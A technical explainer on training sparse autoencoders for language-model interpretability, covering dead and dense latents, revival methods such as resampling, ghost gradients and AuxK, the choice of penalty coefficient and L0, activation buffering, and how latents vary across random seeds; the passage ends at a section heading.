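An SAE with many dead latents can still have useful live ones. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an SAE for GPT-2 XL with 131,072 latents, most of them dead. One live latent responded to anger. Adding its direction to the residual stream made the model write angrily, and damaged the model's predictions less than an existing method did for the same effect. A large share of dead latents therefore shows that training was inefficient, but we can't infer much from it about the quality of any particular live latent.

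### Resampling

The oldest remedy for dead latents is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. The researcher periodically gives the dead latents new weights, aimed at activations that the live latents reconstruct badly.

Mendoza-Smith still used resampling in 2026. Every 1,000 training steps, the procedure finds latents that fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 training samples. For each one, it finds the activation vector in the current batch with the largest error. It then points the latent's decoder direction and encoder row along that error and sets the offset to zero. The latent now fires on similar vectors and reduces their error, so d·r is large and the latent has a good chance of staying active. If more than 80% of the latents are dead, the procedure does nothing.

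Nanda reset dead latents to random weights instead, which he called "the lazy route". By the argument above, this puts a latent back in the position it died from. Nanda suggested that this choice might explain why 60% of his latents were ultra-rare, compared with 7% in Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, where 4% were dead. Width may also have contributed, since most latents in Anthropic's very wide SAEs fell into a similar ultra-rare cluster.

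Resampling can also destroy good latents. Five firings in 256,000 samples is about 1 in 51,000, so Mendoza-Smith's rule will often reset a latent that responds to something rarer than that. Nanda noted the same problem with his own cut-off. A longer window would spare more rare latents, but dead ones would go longer before being reset.

The number of latents that die also depends on what they can represent. To save storage, Mendoza-Smith lets each decoder direction use only some of the activation's dimensions. In one test, each latent could use 200 of 512 dimensions. Under the same resampling rule, 0.7% of latents were dead at the end when each had its own random selection of dimensions, compared with 6.2% when they had to share two fixed blocks. The paper reports this as a roughly hundredfold increase, but it is about ninefold. The check used only 5,000 tokens, so it probably counted some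 rare latents as dead in both cases, but a difference this large suggests that crowding latents into the same dimensions leaves more of them with nothing useful to reconstruct.

### Ghost gradients

Resampling replaces a latent's weights in one jump. In January 2024 Anthropic introduced a more gradual method called ghost gradients, or ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss so that dead latents receive a gradient again. On each training step it works as follows:

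1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error r.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of r.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and r.
5. Scale the result to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential function is never flat. At a raw value of −3, ReLU has a slope of zero but the exponential has a slope of about 0.05, so training can still change the latent. Because the output in step 3 is shorter than the error it should match, the gradient tends to raise the raw values of latents whose decoder directions point towards the error. It also turns the decoder directions towards the error.

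Anthropic reported that very few latents died with this method, and often none. The SAEs were at least as good as those trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the training compute, but Anthropic thought this was often worth it, because without the method more than half of the latents in a large SAE could be dead.

A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so healthy latents had received ghost gradients too. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers also reported that ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that they did not understand well when or why the method worked.

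Google DeepMind's team then tested ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling. At a given L0, SAEs trained with ghost gradients usually recovered less of the model's loss, although they still beat SAEs trained with no remedy. To find out why, Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked out the gradient that each dead latent receives. The method scales the combined output of the dead latents to a fixed length, so if N latents are dead, each gets an update proportional to 1/N. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, a single dead latent would get an update about 5,000 times as large as it would if half the latents were dead. This scaling is unjustified, because the update needed to revive one latent shouldn't depend on how many others are dead.

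Rajamanoharan fixed this by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. If N of the SAE's n latents are dead, the update becomes proportional to (1/N) × (N/n) = 1/n, which no longer depends on N. This version did about as well as resampling on models ranging from one layer to Pythia-2.8B.

This probably also explains why Anthropic's bug was helpful. If the code marks all n latents as dead, each one gets an update proportional to 1/n, the same size as with the fix. As this explanation predicts, Google DeepMind found that treating all latents as dead early in training improved the original method but not the corrected one. The bug may also account for some of the disagreement between the companies, since Anthropic's favourable results in January probably came from the buggy code. Anthropic also matched the number of live latents when comparing the methods, while Google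 DeepMind matched L0.

Google DeepMind also found that latents the code had marked as dead occasionally fired strongly. The exponential function turns a raw value of 10 into about 22,000, which could wreck the training run. Capping the function at 1 solved this. Training slowed less than Anthropic had estimated, with each update taking 50% longer and training as a whole taking about 25% longer or less. Even so, the team saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling by default.

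By March 2024, Anthropic had also found that several of its earlier improvements, including ghost gradients, no longer made a meaningful difference after other changes and bug fixes. Ghost gradients seem to have mostly been compensating for problems elsewhere in the training setup.

### Better starting points

The new setup that Anthropic described in April 2024 used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, by the 10-million standard. Two of the design choices follow from how latents die.

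The first is to start each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, by initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose. Early in training the SAE reconstructs very little, so the error r is close to the input x. A latent with direction d in both places fires when d·x is large, which is also when adding d to the reconstruction reduces the error. If the two directions were random and unrelated, the decoder direction would have a negative dot product with x about half the times the latent fired, and firing would make the reconstruction worse.

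The second is to phase in the sparsity penalty. Anthropic raised the penalty coefficient λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. Latents can then move towards useful directions while the penalty that pushes their activations towards zero is still weak.

Researchers sometimes warm up the learning rate too, starting with small updates and gradually making them larger. They hope to prevent a few large, badly aimed early updates from pushing a latent so far below zero that it never fires again. There is little evidence that SAEs need this. Anthropic's April recipe lowers the learning rate at the end of training but does not mention raising it at the start, and Gao and colleagues left out warm-up by default.

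Anthropic says it did not test its choices separately, so we can't tell how much either one contributed. The results also came from SAEs of moderate size, with 131,072 latents in the examples, though Anthropic said it had gone up to several million without trouble. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still had about 22 million dead latents out of 34 million.

### AuxK and the pre-activation loss

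Gao and colleagues combined the matching encoder and decoder with an extra loss called AuxK. As with ghost gradients, the idea is to make dead latents predict the error that the live ones leave behind. AuxK selects the dead latents with the largest raw values on each token and uses only those to produce an estimate r̂ of the error. The total loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²

where α sets the weight of the extra term. This is simpler than ghost gradients because it needs no exponential function. In a TopK SAE, a dead latent may well have a positive raw value that just never ranks high enough to count. AuxK picks the most promising of these and trains them as if they had fired. Once a latent gets good enough at predicting the error, it starts to make the ordinary top k and is no longer dead.

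With both measures, only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were dead. That is a big improvement on 90%, but it still leaves more than a million dead latents out of 16 million.

Very wide SAEs are also short of training signal. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so making an SAE ten times wider took about 4.5 times as many tokens. If L0 stays the same, the average latent is then active on fewer than half as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost nothing to learn from.

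In January 2025 Anthropic published two further measures for its JumpReLU SAEs. One is the pre-activation loss, which penalises latents for staying silent. If latent i has raw value aᵢ and threshold θᵢ, the loss is

λₚ Σ max(0, θᵢ − aᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

This loss term gives a latent a small, constant push upwards on every token where it is below its threshold, and has no effect where it is above. Its coefficient, λₚ, is only 0.000003, compared with around 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty. The coefficient has to be tiny because latents are inactive on most tokens, and a latent that should fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens gets pushed up on the other 99,999.

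Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all use the current reconstruction error to determine a dead latent's direction. The pre-activation loss instead raises a dead latent's pre-activations, regardless of the error, until the latent fires on some input. The ordinary reconstruction loss can then improve it. The pre-activation loss adds little computation because the SAE has already computed the pre-activations and doesn't need a second pass through the decoder.

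The other measure is to use each latent's raw values on a sample of the data to set its starting offset, so that in an SAE with m latents, every latent starts out firing on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens. With 1 million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of tokens, and about 10,000 are active on any given token. Anthropic then gradually reduces the number of active latents by raising the sparsity penalty over the whole of training, instead of over the first 5%. It called the pre-activation loss "extremely helpful" and thought the starting offsets were important too, but gave no figures for dead latents with and without them.

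### Dense latents

Dense latents fire on a large share of all tokens. The cut-off varies, but 10% is common. An SAE's average density is its L0 divided by its width, so a narrow SAE with a high L0 must have dense latents. Gao and colleagues trained one SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token, so its average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens. Dense latents are more puzzling in wide, sparse SAEs, where the average density is far below 1% but a few latents still fire very often.

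The choice of sparsity penalty affects how likely dense latents, those that fire too often, are to appear. The L1 penalty is larger for a strong activation than for a weak one, but an L0 penalty is the same for both, as is a tanh penalty once it has levelled off. A strong, dense latent can remove a lot of reconstruction error, and this benefit more easily outweighs an L0 or tanh penalty. TopK has no penalty and only requires that the latent take up one of the k places. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's tanh SAEs kept their dense latents even when the researchers increased the penalty.

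A small fraction of dense latents can account for much of an SAE's activity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' upper limit of 0.06% for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens would allow nearly 80 such latents in an SAE with 131,000. Together they would account for about 8 of the active latents on an average token, or about a sixth of the total in an SAE with an L0 of 50.

In 2024 most researchers treated dense latents as a nuisance, as Anthropic had with its first tanh SAEs. When Google DeepMind's team used an SAE to decompose a direction that made GPT-2 XL write about weddings, it could interpret almost all the non-dense latents involved. By 2025 some researchers were adding penalties to remove dense latents.

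Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argued that dense latents reflect real structure in the model's activations. They defined dense as firing on more than 10% of tokens and studied mainly the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model, they took an SAE for layer 25, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had many dense latents again. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

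So dense latents respond to something specific in the residual stream and are not purely an artifact of SAE training. This doesn't yet prove that the model uses what they respond to, or that each dense latent represents one thing. The comparison is also imperfect because it matched only the number of latents, and dense directions probably carry much more of the variance.

The researchers also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder rows by that of the decoder directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. For example, similarities of −0.96 and −0.95 give a product of 0.91. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such pairs make sense because a latent's activation can't be negative. If the model represents a quantity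 that can be positive or negative, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. If that quantity is nearly always present, one of the two will be active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents by what they seem to do. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A model always needs this information, for instance to predict when a sentence will end, so one would expect these latents to be dense. In early layers, some dense latents fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Near the end of the model, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. At layer 25, these letter latents made up 20% of the dense ones.

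Another group, 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, lies along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. One can learn very little about these latents from the text they fire on. But removing the direction of one pair from the residual stream made the model's predictions noticeably more certain. Freezing the model's final normalisation step shrank this effect, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence. Other latents in the group had no such effect, so their purpose is still unknown.

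The most surprising group, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues added each direction to the residual stream and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text more closely resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the model's answer was uncertain at most 5% of the time for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, it was uncertain in 53% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that these directions represent whichever topic is current, though they can't rule out a fixed meaning that is too abstract to recognise. If they are right, a label based on examples from many texts won't describe these latents correctly, even if the SAE has learned them well.

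The two views conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Sun and colleagues agree that dense latents are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, which is how most people had judged them in 2024. They made progress with other tests, such as measuring distances within the text or changes in the model's confidence. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in one model, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the signal is real, the SAE may divide it differently from the model, because directions that are active together can be replaced by combinations of one another without worsening the reconstruction.

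## Why small changes in settings change the result

Two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same layer, can end up with very different numbers of dead and dense latents because their settings differ. The settings also interact, so a value that works well in one setup can fail in another. For example, the effect of the penalty coefficient λ in an L1 SAE depends on how large the language model's activations are.

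### One λ at different scales

Suppose every activation vector becomes three times as long. An SAE can reconstruct the new vectors equally well by making its latent activations three times as large. If its squared error was E and its L1 sum was S, its loss is now

9E + 3λS = 9(E + (λ/3)S)

Multiplying the activations by 3 multiplies the squared reconstruction error by 9 but the L1 penalty by only 3. With the same λ, the penalty is therefore a third as large relative to the error, and getting the same SAE requires tripling λ.

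With λ = 2, shrinkage subtracts 1 from the activation of a single latent, so a true activation of 1 becomes 0 and the latent does not fire. After the tripling, the true activation is 3 and shrinkage reduces it to 2. The latent now fires on tokens where it did not fire before, even though the language model represents the same thing.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to grow with depth. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom used the same λ, 0.00008, at all 12 layers. L0 rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then fell below 60 in the last two layers. The share of live latents rose from 80% at layer 0 to 100% from layer 6 onwards. The average strength of an active latent (the L1 sum divided by L0) was about 12 times as high at layer 11 as at layer 0.

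Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that squared error grows faster with the scale of the activations than the L1 sum does, so a fixed λ would push less hard for sparsity in later layers, where activations are larger. That would explain both the rise in L0 and the fall in dead latents, but it assumes that Bloom's code used the plain squared error, and readers who checked the code reported otherwise. One wrote that it divided the error by the variance of the activations, which would make the error term independent of scale, so a fixed λ would push harder in later layers. Another quoted a line that divided the error by the activations' length, which would make both terms grow at the same rate, so λ would push equally hard in every layer.

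The rise in L0 therefore probably has another cause. Bloom thought it made sense for later layers to have more features active at once. His SAEs used more latents on those layers but still reconstructed them less well, with explained variance falling from 99% at layer 0 to 91% at layer 10. Whatever the cause, using the same λ for every layer did not make the SAEs equally sparse.

A value of λ also means little without the exact formula for the loss. Bloom's code averaged the squared errors over the 768 entries of each vector instead of adding them up, which makes the error term 768 times smaller. With a sum, he would have needed a λ of about 0.06 to get the same balance. This is one reason published values of λ can differ by factors of thousands.

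Several methods make λ less dependent on scale. A reader of Bloom's post recommended using the square root of the squared error, as the public library dictionary_learning did, so that both terms of the loss triple when the activations triple. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe rescales the data instead of changing the loss. It multiplies the whole dataset by a constant so that the average length of a vector equals the square root of its number of dimensions. For a residual stream with 768 dimensions, that length is about 27.7, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size.

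Gao and colleagues instead scale each vector to length one, which also removes differences in length between tokens. When every vector is scaled by the same constant, one that is ten times as long as the others can contribute 100 times as much squared error, so training prioritizes reconstructing it. Gao and colleagues believe that one of the main effects of their method is to give less weight to the first tokens of each text.

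Anthropic published results for three values of λ at three places in small transformers. Every run used 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. The error column gives the squared error as a share of a baseline.

| Where the activations come from | λ | L0 | Error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one-layer model | 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |
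| Neurons, four-layer model | 2 | 264.0 | 6.8% | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 12.5% | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 18.5% | 88.4% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 2 | 81.6 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

Even after normalisation, λ = 2 gives an L0 of 82 in one place and 264 in another. Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by five in the one-layer model but by nine or ten in the four-layer model. Normalisation corrects for the overall size of the activations, but not for how many features are active or how their strengths vary, so a researcher who moves to a new layer still has to try several values of λ.

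L0 can be unstable. Anthropic found cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%, probably because very weak activations inflate L0 but add almost nothing to the other two measures. Comparing two SAEs "at the same L0", as most papers do, can therefore be misleading if one of them has many weak activations.

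### Crediting the wrong change

Bloom's release also shows how hard it is to tell which change improved training. Shortly before, he needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens. With his new setup, he trained one with about 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in 3 hours, and its explained variance, L0 and effect on the model's loss were similar. He attributed most of the improvement to ghost gradients, the extra loss term for reviving dead latents. They replaced resampling, which had disrupted training each time, so that he had to wait for the loss to recover. They also seemed to keep so many latents alive that a smaller SAE was enough.

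By the next day a reader had found a mistake in the code, which applied ReLU to the raw values of the dead latents before the exponential function. ReLU turned every negative value into 0, and the exponential then returned 1 for all of them. The slope was zero, so the encoders of the dead latents still got no gradient.

Bloom ran further tests and concluded that the later layers had few dead latents simply because he had made the SAEs smaller. Ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents once he implemented them correctly, but they could not explain his original results. He had missed the bug in his first implementation because he halved the SAEs' width just after adding ghost gradients.

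The smaller width and token count explain the speed-up. The compute for training an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times the number of tokens, so halving the width and using 30% of the tokens makes the job about 6.7 times smaller. This matches the drop in training time from 20 hours to 3.

It is less clear why the smaller job gave similar scores. Bloom had also added a learning rate warm-up and a new starting value for the offset b, and either might have helped. The old run may also have been larger than necessary. He changed several things together, so we can't tell from his results how much each of these mattered. For the offset he used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the training vectors, but he thought the mean might work as well. Gao and colleagues also start from the geometric median, while Anthropic's April 2024 recipe starts from zero,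 so the choice probably isn't critical. The model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs* by jbloom, lists ghost gradients as the method for avoiding dead latents and doesn't mention the bug.

The same release's results also depended on passage length, which its headline figures didn't show. A reader who recomputed the scores found that inserting the SAEs damaged GPT-2 small's performance far more than Bloom had reported. The reader and Bloom looked for a bug until Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while the reader had tested on longer ones. The reader reproduced Bloom's figures on 128-token passages, but the reconstructions became much worse beyond that length.

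The reader's SAEs for Pythia-70M did not have this problem, although he had also trained them on passages of at most 128 tokens. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position in the text, so training an SAE on short passages leaves out the vectors for later positions. Pythia encodes position differently. The reader had also used passages of varying length, which might have helped. Training GPT-2 SAEs on longer passages would be an easy way to check, and Bloom said he would do so.

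Better benchmarks would make it easier to credit improvements correctly, but the existing ones have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the scores in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite. It measures how much each score varies when rerun on the same SAE with a different random seed, whether the score matches the known answer on synthetic data, and whether it distinguishes SAEs from different stages of training. Two of the scores fail more than one of these tests, and the paper recommends that researchers stop using them. The others are noisier than researchers had assumed, so a small gain on one of them could be chance.

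### Width, tokens and learning rate

A wider SAE needs more training tokens and a lower learning rate. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths until the error had almost stopped falling, which they call training to convergence. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens this took grew in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.6, close to the exponent of 0.65 they found for GPT-4. The largest learning rate at which training still converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the width.

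Suppose an SAE with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small converges after 1 billion tokens, and the largest workable learning rate is 0.0004. Doubling the width to 65,536 has three consequences:

- The SAE needs 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as many tokens, or about 1.5 billion.
- Each token takes twice as much compute, so the whole run takes about 3 times as much.
- The largest workable learning rate falls to 0.0004/√2 ≈ 0.00028.

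If a researcher doubles an SAE's width and changes nothing else, training will stop at about two-thirds of the tokens the wider SAE needs, and the learning rate will be too high. The wider SAE may then look worse than the narrow one because of these settings rather than its width. Making an SAE 16 times as wide takes about 5 times as many tokens and 84 times as much compute.

These exponents are approximate. Gao and colleagues tried only a few learning rates for each width, and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate, so the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4. Still, the two models gave similar exponents, and the learning-rate rule fits the pattern in other work. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.001 for SAEs that were often only a few times as wide as the activations, while Anthropic recommended 0.00005 in April 2024 for SAEs with 131,072 latents or more. Differences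 in batch size and in the scale of the data must account for some of the gap.

In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic treats training an SAE like training a language model, choosing the width and number of training steps that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. This usually means stopping before convergence. Gao and colleagues object that loss matters for a language model because people use its predictions, whereas they use an SAE for its latents. A wider SAE can reach a lower error more easily because it has more latents to choose from, so a lower error doesn't show that its latents are better. They think the ideal number of training tokens lies somewhere between the compute-optimal number and the number needed for convergence. This is sensible, but the available compute often determines the choice. Gao and colleagues did not have enough to train their own SAE with 16 million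 latents to convergence.

Whether training runs to convergence or stops early also determines how much the other settings matter. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, while most earlier work had used 2,048 or 4,096. Batch size made a large difference to runs that stopped early but little difference to the final error at convergence, provided they adjusted the other settings to suit. The same was true of gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best one for a fixed amount of compute.

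Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs at convergence, with n latents of which k are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on n, so that error remains at any width. With about 1 million latents and k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356, on a scale where always predicting the average activation gives 1. Doubling the width lowers the error to 0.339, while doubling k at the original width lowers it to 0.313.

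Activating more latents therefore reduces error much more efficiently than adding more latents. The leftover error may come partly from noise or from structure in the activations that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

### Anthropic's settings in 2024 and 2025

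Anthropic has published two complete recipes, nine months apart. Both scale the data in the same way, limit the gradient norm to 1, and lower the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, but most of the other settings changed.

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ | λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) |
| Suggested λ | 5 | 20 |
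| λ rises from zero over | first 5% of training | all of training |
| Suggested learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Tokens per batch | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Training steps | 200,000 as a default | depends on scaling laws |
| Extra loss for silent latents | none | pre-activation loss |

The two values of λ scale different penalties, so they can't be compared directly. In the 2024 recipe, the penalty on a latent grows with its activation, so at λ = 5 an activation of 10 adds 50 to the loss. In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, the tanh function levels off at 1, so at λ = 20 any clearly active latent adds about 20, whether its activation is 2 or 200. A token's vector in a 768-dimensional residual stream has a squared length of about 768 after scaling, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about 20, or 2.6% of that squared length. Keeping λ = 5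 while switching to the new penalty would cut the penalty on every strong latent to a quarter of what Anthropic intended, and would probably give a much higher L0.

The learning rate and batch size also depend on each other. The 2025 learning rate is four times as high, but each update averages the gradient over at least eight times as many tokens. This makes the gradient less noisy, so larger steps are safer than they would be with the old batch size. The default 2024 run covered at most about 820 million tokens, which would allow only 25,000 updates at the 2025 batch size.

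### Whether there is a right L0

These settings all affect L0, but none determines what L0 should be. Anthropic explained in its 2024 notes that losses at different values of λ can't be compared, because λ is part of the loss. It chose λ by looking at which values gave the most useful latents. In most papers, researchers avoid the choice by training SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plotting reconstruction error against L0.

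If about 50 features were active on each token, error should fall quickly as L0 rises towards 50 and slowly after that, giving the curve a bend, or knee, that would indicate the right value. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a knee and found only a smooth curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

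Other measures favour different values of L0. Gao and colleagues found that as L0 rose, latents became harder to explain with simple token patterns, but removing one latent affected fewer of the model's predictions, which they count as an improvement. They also found that the best single latent got better at recognising a known property, such as sentiment or the language of a text, as L0 rose, and then got worse. At an L0 of 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, many latents were dense and the trends no longer held.

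Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. They began with artificial activations built from five perpendicular features. Each was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to appear together with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started another SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the correct directions and mixed some of feature 0 into the latents for the other four. When they made feature 0 less likely to appear when the others did, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

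A small example shows why training does this. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0, 1). Half the time A appears alone, giving the vector (1, 0), and half the time it appears with B, giving (1, 1). The SAE may use only one latent per token. A latent with A's true direction reconstructs the first vector perfectly but misses B in the second, so its squared errors are 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. A latent that mixes the two features, with direction (0.8, 0.6), has errors of 0.36 and 0.04 with the best activation for each vector, an average of 0.2. Training minimises the error, so it favours the mixture. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct directions would give no error, and mixing would not improve on them.

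The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many features correctly, but others were mixed because there were several ways to reconstruct the data. An SAE built with the true directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the one with the true directions, even though hardly any of their latents resembled a true feature.

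The usual plots of error against L0 can make a wrong dictionary look better than a perfect one. This is a serious problem for papers that use them to compare designs, including most of those that introduced Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The same effect may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues saw no knee in the curve. If an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by mixing features, the curve will fall less steeply up to the correct L0, and any knee there will be harder to see.

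No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs that latents were mixing features. Latents that contain some of the same features should have similar decoder directions. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0 and measured the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. It rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They also used a handful of latents at a time to classify text on more than 100 tasks, and performance peaked near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

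Their evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is good, but their evidence for a single correct value is weaker. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the researchers say it is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. On another layer, the best and worst L0 differed by less than 0.1 in classification score, on a scale from 0 to 1. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which suggests that the best threshold differs between latents. In the toy models, the SAE also had exactly as many latents as there were features. A language model probably has far more features than any SAE has latents, and the correct L0 in that case is unclear.

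A reader of an earlier post on this work, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, agreed that there is a correct L0 if the goal is to extract the model's true features. Whether that should be the goal is the main point of dispute, since someone who wants latents for a particular purpose, such as detecting spurious correlations in a dataset, may do better to choose the L0 that best serves that purpose. The reader also asked what happens if the model has an almost endless number of ever rarer features. The reply was that width and L0 are separate problems. No SAE could be wide enough to include all of those features, but only a limited number would be active on any one token, so L0 could still have a sensible value.

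The post also describes an attempt to train an SAE without knowing the correct L0. On toy data with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, the researchers trained one SAE on two reconstruction losses at once, one using too few latents and the other too many. With enough weight on the second loss, the SAE recovered every feature. This is promising, but they had to choose that weight by checking the result against the known features, which isn't possible with a language model.

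JumpReLU may make L0 easier to choose. In the toy model with a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's 2025 recipe, and a wide range of λ gave an L0 close to 11. On Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs also classified text much better than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. But a companion post, *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, concludes that the only reliable method for now is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compare them.

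### Shuffling and storing activations

Training many SAEs to compare them makes it important to supply activations cheaply. Saving them all to disk takes a lot of space. Each vector from GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers, and each number takes four bytes at standard precision. Bloom's 300 million vectors for one layer would therefore take

300,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.92 TB

and the inputs for all 12 layers would take about 11 TB. Larger models need much more. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, 8 billion vectors would take 131 TB.

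Bloom's buffer stores about 500,000 vectors in only 1.5 GB. The language model fills the buffer, and the SAE trains on random batches from it.

Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens are similar. A batch of 4,096 tokens taken in order from passages of 128 tokens would come from only 32 passages. If several of them were about football, the update would favour latents for football, and latents for most other topics would get no useful training. A full buffer holds about 3,900 passages, and a random batch of the same size includes tokens from roughly 2,500 of them. Neel Nanda, whose method Bloom followed, had heard from the researchers behind the original Anthropic work that it was important not to put many tokens from the same passage in a batch.

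Refilling the buffer when it is half empty mixes the passages further. On average, half of a passage's tokens are used before the next refill, a quarter between that refill and the following one, and so on. This spreads the tokens across many batches, alongside tokens from passages that entered the buffer earlier or later. Bloom's text dataset was larger than he needed, so he never trained on the same vector twice. He measured performance on new text and was not worried about overfitting.

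A buffer discards activations after use, so training ten SAEs one after another at different values of L0 means running the language model over the same text ten times. Training all ten at once from the same buffer avoids this, if they fit in memory, as does paying for disk space to store the activations. The cheaper option depends on the size of the language model, because running a large one over hundreds of millions of tokens can cost more than training a small SAE on the activations.

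## Features that change with the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If two SAEs differ only in their seeds and still learn the same latents, those latents probably reflect something in the language model or its text. Latents that appear with one seed and not another depend at least partly on chance.

### Scores can agree when latents do not

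In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The first used the ordinary loss with an L1 penalty. The second, called end-to-end, had to leave the language model's output probabilities unchanged when inserted, but did not have to reconstruct the activation. The third also had to keep the activations in later layers close to their normal values.

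Braun and colleagues trained each of the three kinds of SAE with two different seeds. For each kind, L0 and the damage to the model's predictions were about the same with both seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the training and test texts. When the researchers compared decoder directions, they found that the ordinary SAEs and the third kind had learned similar latents with both seeds, but the end-to-end SAEs had learned quite different ones. There must be many dictionaries that preserve the model's output about equally well, so similar scores across seeds are not evidence that the latents are similar.

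### Matching the latents of two SAEs

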